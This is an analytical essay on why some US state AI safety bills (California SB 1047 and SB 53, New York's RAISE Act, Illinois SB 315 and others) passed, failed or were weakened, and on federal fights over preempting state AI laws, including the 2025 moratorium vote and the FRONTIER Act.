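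A single demand helps a campaign explain itself and notice when legislators have removed the key part. KOSA's supporters could immediately point out that the House bill lacked a duty of care. But a single demand can also make compromise harder, and two years after the Senate's vote they had no federal law, with or without that duty. MADD's demand was as simple as the freeze campaign's, but Congress could meet it with one vote on highway money. AI safety groups that want a law soon would do better to unite behind a specific duty, such as independent audits, than behind a treaty that no legislature can enact alone.

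## Why were some state AI safety bills signed and others vetoed or weakened?

The final position of the leading AI developers has predicted whether state AI safety bills become law better than polls or the size of the supporting coalition. Actors, a large union and two of the world's most cited AI researchers supported California's SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it after most of the big developers objected. OpenAI and Anthropic supported Illinois's SB 315, which became law with a mandatory annual audit that neither California nor New York requires. However, Connecticut's governor signed an AI bill that industry had asked him to veto. Developers may also have become more willing to accept regulation partly because the public wanted it.

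### What SB 1047 would have required

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing power. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth as many calculations, according to *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

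The version the committee analysed put duties on developers at three stages:

1. Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol.
2. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm" and add safeguards. From 2028 it would also need a certificate from an outside auditor. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
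3. After release, the developer had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and certify every year that it was complying.

Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage. It also included damage on that scale caused by a model acting on its own, if the same conduct by a person would be a serious crime.

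A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, and later violations up to 30%. For a model that cost $100 million on that basis, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation and doesn't ban developers from releasing dangerous models.

Wiener amended SB 1047 repeatedly, and FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists ten amended versions. In August he dropped a proposed state division for frontier models and the criminal penalties for lying to it. He also limited the Attorney General's power to sue before harm occurred. The amendments changed the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", which is more familiar in American law.

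The Senate passed the bill in May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed the amended bill on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate approved the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Both chambers passed it comfortably, but opposition in the Senate grew even though the bill had become weaker. This suggests that the campaign against it persuaded some senators, or at least made them pay attention.

### Who was for it and who was against it

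The committee's June list had 39 registered supporters, 19 opponents and a few groups that wanted amendments. Most of the supporters were AI safety groups, small technology firms and investors. Only a few could call on large numbers of Californians. The state council of the Service Employees International Union, for example, represents about 700,000 workers. The opponents were mainly trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, which represents technology companies.

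The coalition behind the bill grew over the summer. Sen. Scott Wiener's office stressed in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the methods behind modern AI, had endorsed it. Parents' groups, employees of AI companies and Elon Musk also supported it. In September, more than a hundred Hollywood stars asked Newsom to sign it, according to Fortune (2024). The president of the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, was among them (Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024)).

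OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that states should leave AI regulation to the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hard against the bill, and some academics, including Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, warned that it would harm open-source AI and university research.

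Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also asked Newsom to veto the bill. In a letter reported by Roll Call (2024), they said that methods for reducing AI risks were still at an early stage, and that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while largely ignoring demonstrable ones such as disinformation and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, issued her own statement opposing the bill.

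### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. His main objection in *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) was that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest could give the public a false sense of security. The bill would also apply strict standards to a large model even when it did something trivial. He wanted rules that could adapt as the technology changed and that drew on evidence about where AI capabilities were heading.

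In his veto message, Newsom rejected two of the opponents' favourite arguments. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and said the state might well need to act alone if Congress did not. This makes it harder to dismiss the veto as a repetition of the industry's arguments.

Governor Newsom's objection to regulating by size does not fit his decision to sign SB 53 a year later. SB 53 also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If size had been the decisive problem in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 as well. SB 53 did partly meet his request for adaptability, because it requires the Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law every year (California Governor's Office, 2025).

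### Four explanations for the veto

Many of the bill's supporters blamed lobbying. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* noted that Andreessen Horowitz had hired a Newsom confidant as a lobbyist, and that Ron Conway, a major Democratic donor with stakes in AI companies, reportedly worked to kill the bill. According to an opinion piece in The Guardian, three of the members of Congress who signed the letter had together received more than $4 million from the technology industry.

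Those members had no vote on SB 1047, but their letter made a veto easier for Newsom to defend. The companies had also lobbied the legislature and lost by wide margins. Lobbying may have worked better on a governor with national ambitions, who had more use for wealthy donors than most legislators did. But *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that Newsom signed 17 other AI bills in the month before the veto, so he was not simply doing what the industry wanted on AI.

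The issue's low salience explains why Newsom could safely veto SB 1047. About six in ten Californians supported the bill in the polls that gave both sides' arguments, but few were likely to choose a candidate because of it. Newsom could not run for governor again, and a presidential election was five weeks away. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) criticised him for ignoring the public, but he suffered no obvious political damage. Low salience doesn't explain why he wanted to veto the bill, though, since most voters would not have punished him for signing it either.

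Division among experts gave Newsom a reason to hesitate. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, told KQED that many people in Sacramento couldn't judge for themselves how the bill would affect the industry. With so many companies calling it dangerous, a veto may have looked like the safer choice. That seems plausible, but Hinton and Bengio had also warned Newsom that not acting was dangerous. A governor worried about catastrophe rather than the economy could have seen the same disagreement as a reason to sign.

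Early drafts of the bill also had flaws. Kohler and Klaus (2024), in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance*, thought these drafts had attracted opposition by including unnecessary provisions, such as the perjury penalties, and unfamiliar legal language that could have had far-reaching effects on open models.

One flaw in the bill concerned fine-tuning, or giving an existing model extra training. In the June version, the original developer remained responsible for a copy that someone else had fine-tuned, unless the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, nearly a third of the amount that made a new model subject to the law. The Assembly committee doubted that any developer could guarantee safety under those conditions. OpenAI said that fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens (pieces of text) could start to change a model's behaviour. That is one 65-millionth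 of the roughly 13 trillion tokens that GPT-4 learned from, according to leaked figures. Someone else could therefore make a safe model dangerous while the original developer was still responsible for it.

Wiener later changed the fine-tuning rule and removed the perjury penalties, and Newsom's veto message mentioned neither. These flaws probably mattered mostly because they helped opponents organise early, and some startups and researchers still opposed the bill after the changes.

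No single factor explains Newsom's veto of SB 1047. The veto carried little political risk because few voters cared strongly, and he could defend it because experts disagreed. The united opposition of most large developers and investors is the most likely reason he vetoed the bill, and the main evidence is what changed before he signed SB 53.

### How SB 53 became acceptable

Wiener was still the sponsor in 2025, and Newsom was still governor. Public opinion had probably changed little. But the bill required much less, experts disagreed less about it, and developers opposed it less strongly.

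When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to advise him on regulating frontier models. Fei-Fei Li, one of the bill's best-known critics, helped lead the group. Wiener built SB 53 around its June 2025 report. According to *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (meetrajeshwar, 2025), Wiener also appealed directly to the major AI companies and worked with the governor's office. In 2024, by contrast, he had complained to KQED that the governor's office did not engage with him as SB 1047 went through the legislature.

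That difference matters because a California governor must sign or veto an ordinary bill as it stands. If a sponsor first learns of the governor's objections when the bill arrives for signature, it is too late to amend the bill to address them.

Opponents won further changes late in the process. The Assembly amended SB 53 so heavily on the floor that the bill had to return to committee for a new hearing on 11 September (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). The final text gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, compared with 72 hours under SB 1047, but they must report an imminent threat within 24 hours.

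Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly endorse SB 53, and did so near the end of the session, according to Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025). OpenAI and Meta did not publicly oppose it. OpenAI had lobbied for a single national standard, but after Newsom signed the law, a company spokesperson called it a "critical path" towards harmonising state and federal rules (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

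The experts' report explains only part of the outcome. Expert agreement helped SB 53 become law, but the bill lost its audit requirement even though independent evaluation of AI systems was one of the report's main recommendations. The audit requirement would have cost developers more than any other part of the bill.

### How New York's governor rewrote the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. As passed, the act was closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. It barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies and investors lobbied Governor Kathy Hochul against it.

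Unlike Newsom, a New York governor can agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it in the next session, and the prospect of a veto gives the governor a strong position in those talks. Hochul first proposed replacing most of the bill with language from SB 53. She signed it in December 2025 after negotiating with its sponsors, Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes.

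The agreement removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The sponsors kept some provisions that go further than California's, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a new office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result but continued to ask for a federal law.

New York's RAISE Act became law, but the governor changed it substantially. The legislature had approved a strong bill despite industry opposition, as California's had in 2024. In both states, the companies got most of what they wanted from the governor.

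### Illinois adds mandatory audits

Illinois went further than California or New York with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The law requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, report dangerous incidents and, from 2028, hire an independent auditor every year. Neither California nor New York law requires such audits, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026), though New York had at first passed a similar requirement (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

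The Illinois bill passed the House unanimously, and only five senators, all Republicans, voted against it. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it, and that Anthropic sent representatives to the signing. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make highly subjective judgements without national standards. Similar objections helped to keep audits out of SB 53 in 2025. They failed in Illinois, probably because the two best-known developers the law would cover had accepted it.

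Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, who helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that an auditor checks only whether a developer is following its own safety plan. A company could therefore follow a poor plan, pass the audit and still release something dangerous. The maximum penalties match New York's. For the smallest companies that must be audited, those with $500 million in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

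Supporters could point to recent events. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, mentioned an AI-inspired mass shooting, an AI-assisted attack on a water utility, and Anthropic's decision not to release its Mythos model to the public because it could carry out cyberattacks. These events gave supporters better arguments than Wiener had in 2024, when almost all the harms his bill addressed had yet to happen.

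### California's voluntary checks

California legislators had tried several times to require AI audits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) lists four bills, including SB 53 and two about chatbots, that required audits in earlier versions but not in later ones. The Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations argued that there was no agreement yet on who was qualified to audit AI or what standards auditors should apply.

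Two bills that Newsom signed in September 2026 address that complaint. SB 813 lets the state recognise expert evaluators, called independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors. But neither bill requires developers to hire an evaluator or auditor. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) explains that evaluators must get the state's approval by 2028 and auditors must register by 2029, but developers don't have to undergo an SB 813 evaluation.

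The July version of SB 813 would also have created a commission to write safety standards, with seats for industry, academics, workers and the public. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, describes a version that instead puts an existing state agency in charge and has it consult working groups.

The July analysis listed no major AI developer among the bill's registered supporters or opponents. TechNet opposed it, and the Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless amended, partly because it doubted that a seven-member commission could know enough about every industry that uses AI. The associations had complained that there were no standards for auditors, but they objected to a bill that would create some. Meeting an opponent's stated objection therefore does not guarantee its support, although the associations'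 specific criticisms of the bill may have been fair.

### Colorado, Connecticut and Utah

A law can still be weakened after it is signed, as Colorado's 2024 AI Act was. The act dealt with discrimination by systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, so it was not an AI safety bill in the sense used here. Governor Jared Polis signed it with misgivings and asked the legislature to revise it. Legislators postponed it in 2025, then replaced it with a narrower law in May 2026, before its main duties had applied. Many ordinary employers and lenders would have had to comply with the original act, so its opponents far outnumbered the handful of firms that train frontier models.

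Connecticut is the clearest exception to the pattern of governors siding with developers. Senator James Maroney had spent years trying to pass a broad AI bill, and Governor Ned Lamont's opposition had helped stop earlier versions. In 2026 the legislature passed SB 5, and Lamont signed it despite an industry request for a veto. The state also set up a pilot that lets it choose up to five expert organisations to assess AI systems. TechNet attributes the pilot to SB 5, although *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* gives the bill number as HB 5222.

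Unlike SB 1047, SB 5 combines several kinds of AI rule, including protections for people who use chatbots, and puts few demands on the training of frontier models. By signing it, Lamont showed that a governor can defy technology companies on AI, but he might not have defied them over a ban on releasing dangerous models.

In Utah, Republican Representative Doug Fiefia proposed a bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. His party held the majority, but the proposal was withdrawn in 2026 after the Republican White House, which wanted to stop states from regulating AI separately, told legislators that it opposed the bill.

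### Comparing the bills

Among the cases below, only SB 1047 had detailed public polling of its own. For the others, the table gives the share of Americans who said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, from the Quinnipiac or Annenberg survey closest to the date of the decision.

| Bill | Polling | Organised backers | Developers' final position | Recent events | What was cut | Outcome |
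|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047, 2024 | 59–62% for the bill after hearing both sides | AI safety groups, unions, actors, parents, researchers | OpenAI, Google and Meta against; Anthropic cautiously favourable | Warnings from AI company staff | New state division, perjury penalties, some powers to sue | Vetoed |
| California SB 53, 2025 | 69% nationally | AI safety and economic justice groups | Anthropic for; OpenAI and Meta not publicly against | Report by the governor's experts | Audits | Signed |
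| New York RAISE Act, 2025 | 69% nationally | AI safety groups, researchers | OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the rewritten version | SB 53 signed in California | Ban on dangerous releases, most of the penalties | Signed after a rewrite |
| Illinois SB 315, 2026 | 74% nationally | AI safety groups | OpenAI and Anthropic for | Mythos; attacks that used AI | Little of substance; audits survived | Signed |
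| California SB 813 and AB 1405, 2026 | 68% nationally | AI safety, children's and privacy groups | None registered on SB 813 in July | Hacking by AI agents | Standards commission | Signed; developers need not take part |
| Colorado AI Act, replaced 2026 | 74% nationally | Consumer and labour groups | Industry wanted changes | Deadline for the 2024 act approaching | Much of the 2024 act | Replaced by a narrower law |
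| Connecticut SB 5, 2026 | 74% nationally | Consumer and labour groups | Industry asked for a veto | Earlier bills had failed | Broader duties in earlier bills | Signed |
| Utah frontier AI bill, 2026 | 65% nationally | AI safety and child safety groups | Unclear | White House campaign against state AI laws | Not applicable | Withdrawn |

The polling column varies too little to explain why some bills succeeded and others didn't, though national polls can hide differences between states.

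Explanations based on public pressure, developers' consent and a determined sponsor often predict the same outcome. Illinois's law, for example, had public support, willing developers and committed sponsors, so it doesn't help to distinguish between them. Only cases where the explanations predict different outcomes do. In the following table, public pressure means broad support with at least some groups organising for the bill.

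| Bill | Public pressure predicts | Developers' consent predicts | A determined sponsor predicts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Signed | Vetoed | Signed | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Signed unchanged | Vetoed or weakened | Signed unchanged | Weakened |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Signed | Vetoed | Signed | Signed |
| Utah's bill | Passed | Unclear | Passed | Withdrawn |

Developers' consent correctly predicts the outcome in two of the three cases where it makes a prediction, while the other explanations are right in one of four. This advantage is slight and depends on treating bills about quite different subjects as comparable. However, the companies' position was the better predictor for both of the bills that put the strictest duties on frontier developers.

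AI developers seem to have had more influence over governors than over legislatures. Legislators in California and New York passed strong bills over the companies' objections. To stop a bill in the legislature, a company has to persuade dozens of people, most of whom know little about AI, but once it passes, the company only has to persuade the governor. Governors are also responsible for the whole state's economy, so they worry more when companies threaten to leave.

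Timing is a particular problem for the explanation based on public pressure. Illinois's legislature had approved mandatory audits by the end of May 2026. The hacking by AI agents became public after Pritzker had signed the bill, and it caused much more alarm. Yet the bills Newsom signed in September, when that alarm was at its height, let developers decline any evaluation. This doesn't show that the alarm had no effect, because SB 813 had been moving through the legislature as a voluntary scheme since 2025, and a sponsor can't easily make a voluntary scheme mandatory in the last few weeks of a session.

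Whether a governor faced voters in 2026 does not clearly explain who supported AI safety bills. Hochul, Pritzker and Lamont sought re-election that year and signed AI laws, while Newsom and Polis could not run again. But Hochul weakened hers before signing it, and Newsom signed three AI safety measures after his veto. Matsusaka found that term limits made little difference to how legislators voted, and the same may be true of governors.

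California would probably not have passed SB 53 when it did if Wiener had not been willing to try again after a veto. But every bill in the table had someone pushing it, so determination alone can't explain why some succeeded and others failed. On his second attempt, unlike the first, Wiener accepted a much weaker bill and negotiated with the governor early.

### Did public pressure change the developers' minds?

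If companies agreed to regulation because they feared something worse, public pressure may deserve part of the credit that seems to belong to developers' consent. A company deciding whether to accept a bill can compare its cost with what might happen if the bill fails. Write *c* for the cost of complying with the bill, *C* for the cost of a stricter law, and *p* for the chance that the stricter law passes if this bill doesn't. Ignoring the cost of lobbying, the company should accept the bill if

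*c* < *p* × *C*.

Suppose a transparency law would cost a developer $5 million and a law with heavy liability would cost $100 million. The developer should accept the first if it thinks the second has more than a 5% chance of passing. Legislators can win its consent by lowering the bill's cost (*c*), and the public can do so by raising the chance of a stricter law (*p*).

Lower compliance costs largely explain why SB 53 fared better than SB 1047. SB 53 dropped the most expensive parts of the earlier bill, and several developers already published safety plans like the ones it requires. Illinois's SB 315 is harder to explain this way. It added audits, yet OpenAI moved from silence to open support, so something other than cost must have changed.

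OpenAI gave consistency as its reason. Caitlin Niedermeyer, from its global affairs team, told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the company preferred federal rules, but that California, New York and Illinois could help create "a de facto national direction of travel" by passing similar laws. Once two large states had acted, a third similar law added little to developers' costs and reduced the risk of 50 different ones. Public support had helped make state inaction unlikely, so OpenAI's motive partly reflected public pressure.

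Anthropic's views also changed as AI became more capable. In 2024 the company thought the law would probably come to require third-party testing, but that it was too early to settle the details. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was arguing for mandatory tests and for government power to block unsafe models, because risks that had been abstract were now "clearly here". The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 813 quotes both positions. Amodei was asking for more than any state had passed, which is hard to explain as a concession to voters. Strict rules could also burden Anthropic's competitors, so concern about risk may not be its only motive.

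Developers still favour some kinds of regulation over others. A blog, anintent, reports second-hand that OpenAI had earlier supported a separate Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for catastrophes. That position would make commercial sense, because the cost of a yearly audit is easier to predict than the cost of a lawsuit after a disaster. If so, the developers' support for SB 315 is weak evidence of how they would respond to another bill like SB 1047.

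Company consent may also have had less influence than it appears to have had, because it came late. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in the final weeks of the session, and OpenAI praised it only after Newsom had signed it. A company may announce its support because it expects a bill to pass and would rather share the credit than lose in public. Its private lobbying in the preceding months would be better evidence of what it wanted, but companies rarely publish that.

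### What eight bills cannot settle

Each of the three explanations can be present or absent, which gives eight possible combinations. Even if the bills were spread evenly, there would be only one for each combination, and in practice some combinations have more than one bill and others have none. No bill in the table combined strict duties on frontier developers, united opposition from them and constituents who threatened to vote on the issue, so it is impossible to say whether strong public pressure can overcome developers' opposition to the provisions they care about most.

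The comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53 is closer than the others because the state, sponsor and governor were the same. But the bill's content, the experts' advice and the companies' position all changed within a year. Newsom might have signed a bill as mild as SB 53 even if OpenAI had fought it, or signed SB 1047 if OpenAI had accepted it, although neither situation arose.

Comparing well-known bills also leaves out most of the bills that died in committee. The comparison understates developers' influence if they stopped many strict bills there, or the importance of organised supporters if most bills died because nobody outside the legislature asked for a hearing.

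## Why has public pressure blocked federal AI measures more easily than it has passed them?

On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's tax and spending bill. By December 2026 Congress had neither overridden those state laws nor passed a federal AI safety law. Much of the pressure in 2025 came from state officials protecting their powers and from conservative activists with large audiences. State officials have no such reason to campaign for a federal safety law, and they have opposed one that would limit those powers.

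### How the moratorium reached the Senate

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a moratorium in May 2024. A year later House Republicans put one into the budget bill, which the House passed by a single vote. They added it so quietly that opposition only picked up after the vote, according to Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*.

Republicans were using a reconciliation bill to avoid the filibuster. Every provision in such a bill has to affect the budget, and a ban on state AI laws doesn't obviously do so. Senator Ted Cruz therefore tied the ban to $500 million in new broadband grants. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* explains that a state that took any of this money and then regulated AI would also risk its share of an existing $42.5 billion fund. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on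 the rules, surprised experienced lobbyists by allowing the provision.

Supporters of the moratorium argued that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies and help China. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investor Andreessen Horowitz had asked the White House for some form of preemption. American Edge, a lobbying group that Meta has funded, told reporters it was spending at least $1 million on advertisements for the moratorium. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed the moratorium because it offered no federal rules in place of the state ones.

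Opponents of the moratorium included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and legislators from all 50 states, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. About 260 state legislators signed one letter. Demand Progress organised more than 140 civil society groups. Parents who had lost children to online harms also wrote to Congress, including Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. Musicians wanted to protect Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of an artist's voice.

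If every Democrat voted to remove the moratorium, opponents needed four Republican votes. Obsolete named five Republicans who had objected or expressed concern: Marsha Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott.

### The compromise that lasted a day

On the weekend before the vote, Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on children's safety and the use of people's voices and likenesses. But even an exempted law could not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. According to a legal summary published by Obsolete, the text probably failed to protect the laws its drafters wanted to save.

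Many people thought the deal had settled the matter. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recalls that its writer responded by complaining that the AI safety movement kept losing every major policy fight.

Mike Davis, a conservative activist who runs the Article III Project, thought the compromise was worse than the original. A Verge article by Tina Nguyen, reproduced by techyes, describes how he won over Steve Bannon, a podcaster and former Trump adviser, and the two spent the next 24 hours campaigning against the deal. Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025), an Associated Press story, reports that Davis urged Bannon's audience to phone their senators. Davis said he also texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral.

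Blackburn abandoned the compromise on Monday night and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision. Blackburn said the new wording had problems and states had passed protections while Congress had failed to. The Senate voted after four the next morning.

### What the 99 votes meant

Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. Brown and O'Brien (2025) report in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he said his compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn hadn't backed out. He had an obvious reason to say so, but an opponent of the moratorium, Jim Steyer of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, similarly said that hours before the vote it had looked as if the measure might survive. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep the moratorium, opposed the entire budget bill.

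Once a majority is certain to remove a provision, the remaining senators gain nothing by defending it. Defending the moratorium would have annoyed bereaved parents and governors, and delayed a tax bill that most Republicans wanted. The vote could therefore have been 99 to 1 even if only 52 senators sincerely opposed the moratorium.

The real margin was probably a few votes. If Blackburn had kept to her deal, opponents would have needed all four of the other Republicans on Obsolete's list, and Cramer and Scott had only expressed concerns. Republican leaders tried again within five months, so the vote hadn't persuaded them that the idea was hopeless.

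### How much of the pressure was grassroots?

Citizens contacted their senators. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Urgent Americans call your senators and tell them you oppose*, listed phone numbers and asked readers to call every day. Issue One, a campaign group, later told its supporters that "collective action" had helped to stop the provision. But there seems to be no public count of the calls, and Issue One has an incentive to credit earlier letters because it wants supporters to send more. Senators were also hearing from supporters of the moratorium, including the American Innovators Network, which told The Texas Tribune (2025) that it was using targeted emails, calls and texts.

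State officials were better placed to influence senators than most callers. The moratorium would have taken away their powers, so they had the kind of concentrated stake that Olson thought led people to act. They were already organised and knew the senators. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped to pass a child protection law that the moratorium would have undone, and her legislature would not meet again for two years. Blackburn may have had a particular reason to listen, since she announced five weeks later that she was running for governor of Tennessee.

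Bannon and Davis had both an audience of committed Republicans and direct access to the president. Their audience's involvement made the campaign partly public pressure, but Bannon and Davis started it and chose its target. It also helped that, as Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) notes, Trump never said anything specific about the ban, so Republicans could vote against it without openly defying him.

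The timing suggests that Bannon and Davis helped change Blackburn's mind. She agreed to a deal even though governors, attorneys general and parents had already objected, then dropped it during the activists' campaign. However, she may have done so because lawyers and child safety groups had found faults in the text, or for all these reasons together. The earlier opposition also mattered, since it had made the vote close enough for one senator to decide.

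Calls from ordinary citizens were probably the least important of the three kinds of pressure, although nobody can measure their effect. AI safety groups helped defeat the moratorium as a small part of a coalition that included governors, so the vote isn't evidence that these groups have a large base in congressional districts.

### The return of preemption

In November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republicans were considering a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill, and Trump called for one. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) explains that the defence bill was attractive because many members feel they have to pass it. Much the same coalition objected. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and Paul among the opponents, along with Governors Newsom, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Congress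 passed the defence bill without the ban.

Trump then tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws.

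A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so these measures depended on winning in court or scaring states into backing down. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued at each step that the administration lacked the authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that Colorado replaced its AI Act before any court ruled on the suits that the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had brought against it. Colorado's governor had wanted changes since 2024, so the suits don't fully explain the replacement.

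The administration had a clearer success in Utah, against Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a House committee approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to that chamber's majority leader in February 2026, calling the bill "unfixable".

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a framework asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would have barred states from regulating AI development, but Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that it would have let them keep enforcing general child protection laws. After 2025, even supporters of preemption seem to have concluded that they could not overcome opposition from parents.

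### The FRONTIER Act

The most serious attempt to combine preemption with safety rules came from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. According to the Institute for Law & AI, Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had moved her to act. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have required safety plans and audits from the largest developers, and barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models.

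Industry groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft. Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO objected to its preemption, and the co-chairs of a House commission on AI, including the Democrat Ted Lieu, said it could not be a basis for productive dialogue (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). On 16 June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. State legislators had opposed the 2025 moratorium because it gave them nothing in return, but this bill contained stronger duties than most states had passed.

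Obernolte and Trahan split the draft into separate bills, and on 23 July they introduced the safety rules as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size:

| Developer | Main duties in the July bill |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
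| Large: over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large: over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years | Also hire a licensed outside body to judge whether its precautions are good enough |

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Most violations could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, whereas California's SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. In exchange, states could not impose new duties on developers for outside audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the summary, this clause is aimed at the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

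This narrower preemption won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft. ARI thought the bill was an improvement but still wanted changes to its preemption, and a way for whistleblowers to report violations.

On 19 November, after her party had won the House, Trahan published an outline that switched to floor preemption, which would leave stronger state laws in force. The new version would also add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build other AI systems (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

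Floor preemption raises a difficult legal question when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. If a state required more frequent audits but allowed more time to report incidents, somebody would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall. Trahan had not published the bill's full text by the end of November. The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the bill.

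### Why it is easier to block

A campaign focused on one veto point can lower a bill's chances much more than it can raise them. A hypothetical bill that must pass eight stages, with an 80% chance at each, has a 17% chance overall. Supporters who guarantee its passage at one stage raise that chance only to 21%, while opponents who block it at one stage reduce it to zero.

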